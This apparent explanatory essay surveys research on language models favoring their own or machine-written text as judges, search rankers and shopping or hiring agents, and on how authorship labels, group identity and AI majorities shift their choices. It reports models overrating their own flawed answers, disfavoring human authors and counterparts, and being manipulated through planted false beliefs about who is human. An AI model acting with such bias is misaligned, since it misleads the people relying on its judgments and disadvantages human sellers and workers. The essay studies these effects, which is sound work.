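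Professional writers' standards can also change. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers chose between human and AI passages without knowing the source. Some who had picked the AI passage questioned their criteria for good writing once they learned who wrote it, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Surveying the same writers before and after this discovery might give two different human baselines for the same texts.

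When people judge reasons, the author seems to matter less. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. They identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time, and agreed with human and AI justifications about equally overall. Human judges thus favor AI text in some experiments, human text in others and neither in the rest. If an AI agent favors AI text more than human shoppers do when choosing kettles, we cannot assume the same gap for abstracts or stories.

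### Removing a judge's guesswork

Another approach uses no human judges and compares a model with itself. It comes from research on models that developers use to grade other models' answers. Several studies had found that these model judges favor their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of this preference came from judges that were guessing.

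Suppose a model gets a math problem wrong. A researcher later shows it two solutions, its own wrong one and another model's correct one, and asks it to pick the better one. A model that couldn't solve the problem may not be able to tell which solution is correct. If it guesses, it picks its own half of the time, and the older studies would count each such choice as self-preference.

The Evaluator Quality Baseline, as Roytburg and colleagues call their remedy, estimates how much of this would happen anyway:

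1. Select the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer by another model.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer over the reference.
3. For the same questions, find answers by other models that were also worse than the reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for those.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first and average over the questions.

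excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

Guessing affects both terms equally, so it drops out, leaving the extra credit that a judge gives an answer for being its own or for having some feature that its own answers share. The researchers could check automatically which answers were wrong for math, code and multiple-choice questions, but they relied on other models to decide which answer was worse for open-ended tasks.

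Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table gives some of their results.

| Judge | Test | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | MATH500 | 48.1% | −1.5 |
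| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |

On MATH500, a set of math problems, measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76%, because most judges, including Qwen2.5 3B, voted for other models' wrong answers about as often as for their own. Seven of the 11 judges voted for their own wrong answers no more often than for other models'. The 98.76% is an average of relative changes, so a judge that voted for other models' wrong answers more often than its own counts as a fall of more than 100%. Such judges offset Qwen2.5 72B, which still favored its own wrong answers by 20 percentage points. Average self-preference fell from about 39 percentage points to about 2. The 72B result is statistically significant but rests on only 20 problems,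 because the strongest models make few mistakes to study.

After accounting for the baseline, the evidence that judges favored their own answers was clearer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The average fell there too, from about 49 points to about 7, but seven of the 11 judges (all five Qwen2.5 models and the two largest Llama models) still favored their own wrong answers by a statistically significant amount. Six judges chose their own wrong answers more than half of the time, compared with only one on MATH500. Guessing alone doesn't explain this, because random votes between two options would average about half.

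A judge could exceed half without any self-preference if it consistently judged a wrong answer to be correct. If that answer were B, the judge would vote for a solution that ends in B, whoever wrote it. The baseline would not remove this effect if other models' wrong solutions ended in C. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the other models' solutions that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so the reasoning around the answer is a likely source of the preference. The researchers suggest that training teaches models to favor certain ways of arguing, and that the same preferences then shape the answers they write, but they did not test this.

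The baseline can also change which models look worst. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, Qwen2.5 3B voted for its own worse answers 41.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for the larger Qwen2.5 14B. After subtracting the baseline, the small model had an excess of −2.3 points and the larger one 9.2, so someone choosing a judge by the raw rates would have rejected the less biased model. GPT-4, comparing news summaries, was almost 18 points below zero, meaning it favored other models' worse summaries over its own.

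The method has two weaknesses for adverts, though neither matters much for math. Matching adverts as "worse than the reference" is coarse, since one poor advert can be much poorer than another. And where models decide which answer is worse, they may have the same preferences as the judge. The results also cover only models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may guess less.

Every text in the comparison comes from a model, so the finding is not evidence against AI–AI bias. But the method can be adapted to test for that bias. A researcher could first measure how often an agent picks the more polished of two human-written adverts, then how often it picks an AI-written advert over a human-written one that is less polished by the same amount. Only the amount by which the second rate exceeds the first would be a preference for AI.

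### What a convincing test would need

- **Equal facts.** Every writer works from the same fact sheet, and people check that each text includes all of the facts and adds none.
- **Several writers.** For each item there is a text by an amateur, one by a professional copywriter, one by the choosing model and one by a different model. This separates polish, machine prose and self-preference.
- **Goods that differ.** Some pairs offer the same item, and others pit a better or cheaper item against a worse one. The researchers lower the price of the human-written offer until the agent switches, which puts the preference in dollars.
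- **Known outcomes.** Repair success, return rates or later replications of a paper show who chose well, so that neither people nor models are right by definition.
- **Enough human judges.** If judges' individual rates vary by 15 points around the average, six judges leave a standard error of about 6 points and 100 judges leave 1.5. The judges should be people who buy such things, and they should guess the author after choosing.
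- **The same rules for people and models.** Both see each pair in both orders and may answer "no preference", and the researchers count those answers in the same way.
- **Current agents.** The choosers are the models that now shop or screen for people, with several differently worded requests for each task.

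## A model's own text and other models' text

When an agent that runs on Claude picks an advert that Claude wrote, it may be favoring Claude's writing in particular or AI writing in general. The difference matters to sellers. Suppose 50% of buyers' agents run on model A, 30% on model B and 20% on model C. Suppose also that an agent picks the advert it favors 70% of the time, and splits its choices evenly when it favors neither. The table shows the share of bookings that the first advert in each pair would win.

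| Pair of adverts | If agents favor only their own model's text | If agents favor all machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's against the unaided repairer's | 60% | 70% |
| Model C's against the unaided repairer's | 54% | 70% |
| Model A's against model C's | 56% | 50% |

If agents prefer text written by their own model, a seller's success depends on which vendor they chose. A seller who uses model C loses to one who uses model A and does only a little better than a repairer who writes without help, because any single agent treats the repairer's advert no worse than a rival model's. Sellers would do best to use whichever model most buyers use, which helps the largest vendor. If agents instead prefer all machine-written text, the choice of vendor doesn't matter, and people who write their own adverts are at a disadvantage as a group.

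The product experiment by Laurito and colleagues suggests that models prefer AI-written text in general, not just their own. The four models other than GPT-4 each chose GPT-4's descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time. If they had favored only their own writing, they would have done so about half of the time. Self-preference may add to this result but can't be the main reason for it.

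### How strong self-preference is

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models each answer the same 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored the answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a win only if it picked the same answer both times.

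self-preference = (share of pairs where the model picks its own answer both times) − (share of pairs of other models' answers where it picks a designated one both times)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, at 30.7 points (74.1% − 43.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, at −22.9 points (19.3% − 42.2%). Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three showed no clear preference.

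More capable models did not show less self-preference. Yang and colleagues tested whether each model could pick the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models did so at least 80% of the time. Six of them favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four favored other models' answers by more than 8, and three fell in between. LongCat was the most accurate, at 87%, and also the most biased toward itself. The average quality of a model's answers did not predict its bias either. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did little better than guessing even on these easy pairs. Models had to reply with a single letter, which may have suited these two badly, so their bias figures mean little.

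To reduce the bias, the researchers had a model choose the better answer on each of the five qualities separately, then picked the answer that won on most of them. In four models with strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of that drop came from LongCat, where the bias fell by 69.9%. In the other three it fell by less than a fifth on average. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

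The subtraction in the formula does not remove a model's general taste for a style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their definition includes every pair of other models' answers both ways round, so if a model consistently picks answer X over answer Y, the pair adds one success and one failure, whatever X and Y look like. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the model is consistent, whichever style it likes. A model that likes long answers and also writes them would score high on self-preference even if it did not recognize any answer as its own.

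Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reduced the role of taste by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They measured how often a model wrongly passed its own failed answers and those of unrelated models. On coding problems, GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failed answers and about 2% of the others', a ratio of 20.

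Part of that gap arises because a strong model makes subtler mistakes, which every judge finds harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in four of five groups. The rest could be favoritism, but a model that misread a problem when writing the code may also misread it again when checking. On medical answers, with a panel of models as the reference, GPT-5 was 1.5 times as likely to overrate itself, while two Llama models were harsher on their own answers than on other models'.

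Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found self-preference in models that read images as well as text. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 photographs, then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each writer's captions were, all 12 models still rated their own captions unusually highly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. The adjusted scores measure how far a judge departs from the other 11, not how many points it adds, so a small bonus that no other judge gives can look large.

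The models also favored related models. LLaVA-1.5 overrated two successors whose developers had reused parts of its training pipeline, and among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 ratings of one another were favorable. Koyama and colleagues nearly eliminated the bias by combining five judges, and the combination agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did alone. The results for related models also blur the distinction between a model's own text and other models' text. If developers keep training new models on older models' output, more machine text will resemble any given model's own.

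### What each possible cause predicts

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for favoring machine text, and each predicts a different pattern of choices.

| Possible cause | The chooser's own text | Text by unrelated models | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing its own text | Favored | Not favored, unless the chooser mistakes it for its own | Not favored |
| Familiar wording | Favored most | Favored | Favored when predictable |
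| Training that rewards a style | Favored | Favored if it has a similar style | Favored if it has that style |
| Absence of dialect or class markers | Favored | Favored | Favored if it has no such markers |

Only recognition predicts a bias limited to the model's own text. The other three predict a bias for machine text in general, but under them an advert would be penalized for not being written in the favored way, whether a person or a model wrote it.

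### Recognizing its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favor their own text because they can recognize it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarized 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. Each model then saw its own summary of an article next to one by a person or another model. In one test it had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the better summary. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence across the two orders.

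GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries, and accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

Fine-tuning might have changed the models in some other way, so Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels. Recognition and preference had the same linear relationship in those versions. They also checked whether fine-tuning had produced better summaries, which would make the preference reasonable, but the models slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning.

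These checks make the explanation more credible but don't prove it, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. A model may use the same features of a text to judge which summary is better and which is its own. For example, a model that favors and writes short, plain sentences can pick the plainer summary both times.

Newer evidence on recognition is mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models were poor at telling whether a single text was their own, and that hints about the candidate authors barely helped. On coding problems, however, Pombal and colleagues found that nine downloadable models were 1.88 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failed solutions as those of unrelated models when they recognized the output as theirs, and 0.72 times as likely when they did not. The difference was smaller for medical answers and smaller still for simple instructions. *AI Self-preferencing in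 Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) also treats recognition as a plausible cause of the bias it found in résumé screening.

If models favor text they recognize as their own, but mistake other models' text for it, they could end up favoring AI text in general. Llama 2 could tell its own summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it was in effect telling AI text from human text. All three models also preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. A decisive test would train a model until it can no longer recognize its own text. If its preference for that text stayed the same, recognition would not be the cause.

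### Familiar wording

Language models work by predicting the next word, so they can measure how surprising a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n words (strictly, n tokens, which are words or pieces of words) to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words "boils water quickly" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. If the seller writes "boils water pronto" instead and the model gives "pronto" a probability of 1/64, the perplexity rises to 8.

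Models usually write likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Other models also assign those words high probability because they learned from similar text. If a model treats predictable wording as a sign of quality, it will favor its own text most and other models' text somewhat less.

Most of the evidence comes from search. Many search systems use a small language model to convert a query and each passage into lists of numbers, then rank the passages by how closely their lists match the query's. Dai and colleagues found that such systems often rank an AI-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning, an effect they called source bias.

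Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) attributed source bias to perplexity in *Perplexity Trap*. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Human annotators found that the versions differed little in quality. Across three collections, the versions with lower average perplexity received higher average relevance scores, with correlations stronger than −0.8.

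Because rewriting might still change the meaning slightly, Wang and colleagues also ran a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. The estimated effect of perplexity on the score was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of search model and collection, and statistically significant in 10.

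The regression assumes that a passage's author affects its score only through perplexity. Because the author variable has only two values, the estimate is the difference in scores between AI and human passages divided by the difference in perplexity. If AI passages scored 0.6 higher and their perplexity was 20 points lower, the estimate would be −0.03 per point, even if they scored higher because they were more specific. The temperature experiment is better evidence because a model wrote every version.

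A more direct test did not support the explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, used the search model itself to measure the perplexity of human passages and their AI rewrites, then checked whether the passage with the lower perplexity in each pair also received the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the ranking, this should happen in well over half of the pairs. It happened in about half or fewer, and in only 42.2% for a model called Contriever on a collection of scientific claims.

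*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also weakens the perplexity explanation. It had models judge selections that they or other models had made, so writing style could not reveal the author. A model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, but the models showed no significant preference for their own once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

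Familiar wording may still contribute to a chatbot's preference for AI adverts, because a chatbot writes text as well as judging it, while a search model only ranks it. Fang and colleagues found that models preferred even summaries written by a model with 1 billion parameters, which is consistent with this explanation. An experiment could settle this by giving an agent two machine-written adverts that state the same facts but differ in perplexity, or how surprising their wording is. If the agent chose the more surprising advert half the time, the explanation would fail.

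### Training that rewards a style

The search experiments suggest that training a model to match queries with passages is another cause. Xion and Nejdl followed several search models through their training. They measured each model's preference as its ranking score for human passages minus its score for AI passages, divided by the sum of the two. Before Contriever was trained on which passages answer which queries, it favored human text, at +19.9% on the scientific claims. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries matched with relevant passages, it clearly favored AI text, at −25.5%.

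On a collection of questions answered from Wikipedia, training with the original human passages moved Contriever's figure to +96.4%, while training with AI rewrites of the same passages moved it to −49.7%. The same model can therefore acquire either preference, depending on its training examples.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, explain how MS MARCO could have this effect even though it dates from 2016, before chatbots were writing web pages. The passages it labels as relevant are more predictable and use slightly more specific words than its other passages, and AI passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A search model that learns from human text to score passages with these features higher will also score AI text higher for having them.

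The results fit this account. Huang and colleagues tested 13 search models on 14 collections. The five models trained on passages marked as relevant favored AI text in all 70 combinations, even when the researchers made the AI passages longer than the human ones. The other eight had mixed preferences. But perplexity itself mattered little. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, its correlation with the relevance score was between −0.033 and −0.021, which accounts for at most about a tenth of a percent of the variation in scores, so the models had evidently learned something broader than predictability.

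Something similar could happen in chatbots. Developers train them to produce answers that raters like, which may teach a model to both write in and reward a particular style. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that this could make a model seem to favor itself. Models from companies that reward similar styles would then favor one another's text, while models trained toward an unusual style would mainly favor text from their own family, as LLaVA-1.5 did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accordingly tries to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used in this later stage of training.

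This explanation accounts for the most evidence, including the preferences within model families and for other vendors' text. Its main weakness is that the best experiments tested search models, which don't follow instructions or give reasons. Researchers could repeat Xion and Nejdl's test on a chatbot by having it choose between adverts before and after its developers train it on ratings. If it favored AI adverts just as strongly before that training, the ratings would not be the source of the preference.

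### Absence of dialect or class markers

Spelling, grammar and word choice in human prose can suggest a dialect, a social class or a first language other than English, and machine prose usually lacks these signs. Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that AI makes covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. A model could therefore favor AI adverts because it rates some human ones lower for showing such signs.

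Laurito and colleagues believe that the preference probably combines such social biases with a separate response to the difference between human and machine prose. A rough calculation shows how much the social biases would have to explain. Suppose a model always rejects a human text with such markers and has no preference otherwise. If m is the share of human texts that have markers:

preference rate for AI text = m × 100% + (1 − m) × 50%

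The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time. For markers of a disfavored dialect or class to explain this, m, the share of human texts that contain them, would have to be 78%. The models chose the AI-written abstracts 78% of the time, which would require an m of 56%. It is hard to believe that over half of published scientific abstracts reveal a disfavored dialect or class, though many may show that the author's first language is not English. Markers could more easily explain the mild preferences, such as the 56% for GPT-3.5's film summaries, which would require an m of only 12%.

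Researchers could test this by removing the markers from human adverts without otherwise changing the style, and by having a model write adverts in a disfavored dialect. If markers were the whole cause, the edited human adverts would win as often as ordinary AI ones and the dialect adverts would lose, even though a model wrote them.

The answer affects who would be harmed. If markers matter, a well-educated native speaker might lose little by writing adverts without help, while an immigrant repairer might lose most bookings. Laurito and colleagues warn that the bias could be strongest against the people with the least access to advanced AI, who are also least able to pay the gate tax.

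## What changes when the agent is told who is AI and who is human

In the experiments on adverts, abstracts and summaries, nobody told the models who had written each text. In a real market, an agent will often have this information, though it may be wrong. A marketplace may label AI-written listings, a firm's agent may introduce itself as software, and a repairer may promise that a person answers every message. This information can change how the agent judges an advert and how it treats the party behind it.

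### Labels on a text

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation, including the Cockney and science fiction ones, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages fit the style better. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw labels that swapped the names of Queneau and GPT-4. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

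| Who chose | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Attribution bias (swapped minus true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Both people and models favored whichever passage was labeled human, and the models' preference was two and a half times as strong. Each of the 13 models was more biased than people were on average. For a seller deciding whether to disclose AI authorship, the comparison with no labels matters more than the last column. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered preference for the AI passage by 19.6 points among the models and 7.5 among people.

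The human label named Queneau, so the models might have been favoring a famous writer. Haverals and Martin reran the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and then with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The bias was about as large both times. To check whether GPT-4's writing was the cause, they also had 14 models write all 30 versions and judge one another's work. Across 17,596 judgments, the models chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The bias, measured as the gap between the last two figures, was 25.8 points, and it ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across pairings of judge and writer.

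The models gave different reasons for their choices when the labels were swapped. With true labels, they chose GPT-4's Cockney passage in 9 of 39 trials and praised the other passage's heavy phonetic spelling. With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's passage in 35 of 39 trials, and one model called the same phonetic spelling "nearly incomprehensible".

One of the styles forbids the letter e, a rule anyone can check, and GPT-4's passage contained nine. People chose that passage 39% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 18% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. The models chose it 29% of the time with the correct label and 64% of the time with the false one. Language models are bad at inspecting individual letters, so they may have relied on the label instead of evidence they could not read, which would be statistical discrimination. Each of these percentages rests on fewer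 than 40 judgments.

Real adverts often have more than one author. The assisted repairer, for example, could fairly claim shared authorship. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) tested a shared-authorship label in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, using three children's stories that ChatGPT wrote in Italian in the manner of Roald Dahl. Four models each filled in a questionnaire about each story 100 times under each of three labels, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires. The text of each story stayed the same under every label.

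| Question | "Human" | "Human with AI" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it beautiful? (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Is it exciting? (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could it win a literary prize? (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should schools teach it? (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

The shared-authorship label lowered a story's scores only a little on questions about reading pleasure, and about half as much as the plain AI label on questions about literary standing. Scores hardly changed on questions with a more definite answer, such as whether the story contained violence, so labels may matter most where a question leaves room for taste. The 3,600 questionnaires represent far fewer independent opinions, because they come from only four models reading three stories in one genre. The models are also at least a generation old now.

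### Liking the prose but not the label

These results can be consistent with the finding that models prefer AI-written adverts, because a model can favor machine prose without connecting it to AI. It may favor the wording because its training rewarded that style. If it does not recognize the prose as machine-written, it will react to AI authorship only when a label identifies the author as AI. People can have the same pair of attitudes, as when the participants studied by Parshakov and colleagues liked AI answers less once they knew the source.

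Haverals and Martin suggest two explanations for the reaction to the label but did not test either. Training on human ratings may teach models to treat human judgment as the standard. Most mentions of AI writing in the training text may also be critical.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects could combine. The odds of choosing the AI text are the chance that a model chooses it divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that true labels divide these odds by some number L, and that swapped labels multiply them by L:

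odds with true labels = odds without labels ÷ L

odds with swapped labels = odds without labels × L

For the 13 models, the odds of choosing the AI passage were 0.298/0.702 = 0.42 with true labels and 0.641/0.359 = 1.79 with swapped ones. The ratio of these odds, L × L, is about 4.2, so L is about 2.05. The formulas predict that the models would choose the AI passage 47% of the time without labels, close to the observed 49.4%.

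The next table applies this L to the rates at which models chose unlabeled AI offers in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues.

| AI-written offer | Chosen without labels (measured) | Chosen with true labels (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's product descriptions | 89% | 80% |
| GPT-4's abstracts | 78% | 63% |
| GPT-4's film summaries | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5's product descriptions | 66% | 49% |
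| GPT-3.5's film summaries | 56% | 38% |

Accurate labels remove or reverse a mild preference for AI-written text, but a strong preference remains. The figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. L comes from experiments on literary passages, where the word "AI" raises doubts about creativity, and those experiments did not test labels on adverts for kettles or repairs. Using the results of the 14-model test, L would be 1.7 and the first calculated figure would be 83%.

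### "Your own" and "another model's"

A label can also identify a text as coming from the model the agent runs on. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also tested this with ten models, most of them from 2026. The models rated selections instead of prose. Each model had picked 20 of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as a character or an event. The researchers paired a judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally without labels. The judge then rated each selection again, once with the label "your own selection" and once with a label crediting it to another language model.

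Selections labeled as the model's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than those labeled as another model's. The selection's true source changed the score by only 0.02 points, which is no measurable difference. Compared with the unlabeled round, six of the ten models gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores for work labeled as their own without clearly lowering them for work labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's but didn't raise them for work labeled as its own.

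*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also reports a repeat with 90 research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so it did not make the judges more favorable on every criterion.

If a marketplace told every agent which model wrote each listing, a seller whose advert came from GPT would gain with buyers whose agents run on GPT and lose with the others. The experiment doesn't show how human authors would fare, because neither label mentioned people. However, the researchers cite work by Marioriyad and colleagues in which models ranked sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. On that ranking, an advert marked "author unknown" could do worse than one labelled as AI-written.

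### Agents that know whom they face

An agent may also treat the other party differently when there is no text to judge. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, sorted 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. For each pair, an agent chose one of 13 splits, ranging from very generous toward one recipient to very generous toward the other. A fair agent would stay near the middle. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, the agents shifted toward that recipient under all three payoff schemes, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

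The group bias vanished when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which holds back the bias only while the agent believes it is dealing with a person. When the agent was unsure, the bias could return. Wang and colleagues also show that someone can plant false beliefs in an agent about who is human, and the agent may then disfavor real people.

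The group bias may be weaker than this suggests. In most such experiments, the agent hands out points and keeps none, so it loses nothing by favoring its group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that the group effect was largely a product of this setup. Eight agents in two groups played ten rounds, and the researchers gave agents invented histories of earlier rounds. Agents copied what they had seen their group do. When the history showed equal sharing, favoritism was about zero, and when it showed members favoring the other group, all 15 models tested did the same. Models that could track an individual's reputation went by that instead of the group label.

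When an agent books a repair with its owner's money, a bias toward other AIs should be easiest to see if the AI and human repairers are equally good and charge the same price, because choosing the AI then costs the owner nothing extra. A price difference or a record of past jobs would give the agent a reason to ignore the label saying which repairer is an AI.

Group identity can also affect a choice through advice from others. Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people often repeat an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room has given it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a version of his experiment on 12 downloadable models and nine tasks, from comparing line lengths to logic puzzles. They used only questions that a model had already answered correctly by itself. The model then saw the question again, below the answers of seven other participants,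 who all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers scripted those answers and changed only the participants' labels.

| Label on the seven participants | How often the model adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistants, like the model | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own group, named after a color | 16.4% |
| The other group, named after another color | 4.2% |

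Models followed a wrong majority more often when its members were AIs. They followed human majorities less often, but that drop was not statistically significant, even though the models sharply discounted the other color group, which differed from theirs only in name. Soffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the models did not discount people the same way. Training may teach models to defer to people, or the models may have assumed that unlabeled participants in a study are human, in which case the 13.3% for unlabeled majorities already describes a human majority.

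When six AI participants gave the wrong answer and one human gave the right one, the models sided with the AI majority more often than they did when no human objected. If a repairer's page carried six warnings from other buyers' agents and one satisfied review from a customer, an agent with this bias would give the customer's review too little weight, and might even trust the six warnings more because of it.

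Reasoning step by step before answering removed most of the effect. The models adopted the unlabeled majority's wrong answer only 6.7% of the time, and the AI and human labels no longer made a significant difference. The risk is therefore greatest when a firm saves money by using a small model that answers without reasoning first. The 12 models came from older families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and each exchange lasted a single turn, so it is unknown how large the effect would be in longer interactions between current agents.

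How much a model trusts a counterpart can also depend on who it is told the counterpart is. In a trust game, one player sends money, the amount is increased, and the other player decides how much to return. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a model's transfers changed when the other player was described differently, for example as a person, a user of an AI assistant or an AI agent, even when the record of past play stayed the same. One version of the model OLMo, after training that made it less cooperative, sent $3.5 to a device and $1.5 to a person with the same record of exploiting others. After the opposite training, OLMo sent the device $6.5. A developer's choice of training data can therefore change how a model treats a machine counterpart, even if no one wrote a rule about it.

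### Hiring a person or a machine

In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, such as estimating air traffic or recommending music (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). Every model's average rating was higher for the human expert, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

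The same models behaved differently when they had to choose. The researchers showed them ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so an unbiased model would bet on it half of the time. When the predictions were about students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time. In 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, they were significantly more likely to pick the better predictor when it was the algorithm. There was no such gap when both predictors were called algorithms.

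A model's statements about whom it trusts are therefore a poor guide to whom it would hire. The results changed when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. Trust ratings were close to neutral and favored the algorithm more often than before. The newer models mostly bet on the better record, and their remaining preference for algorithms was small and of borderline significance. A repairer with a good record that an agent can read faces less risk of being passed over by these models than by the older ones.

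Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, gave models a reason to favor a person. They had 21 models act as managers who assign projects to a human or an AI worker. The manager knew how accurate each worker was and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with other work. The researchers also gave the task to people, and described each manager's choices with one formula:

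chance of choosing the human = σ(b₀ + b₁ × accuracy gap + b₂ × enjoyment)

The accuracy gap is the human's accuracy minus the AI's, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Dividing b₁ by b₂ gives an exchange rate, the points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy, which was 3.46 for people. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%, a typical person would still choose the human once the enjoyment score, which can go up to 100, passes about 35.

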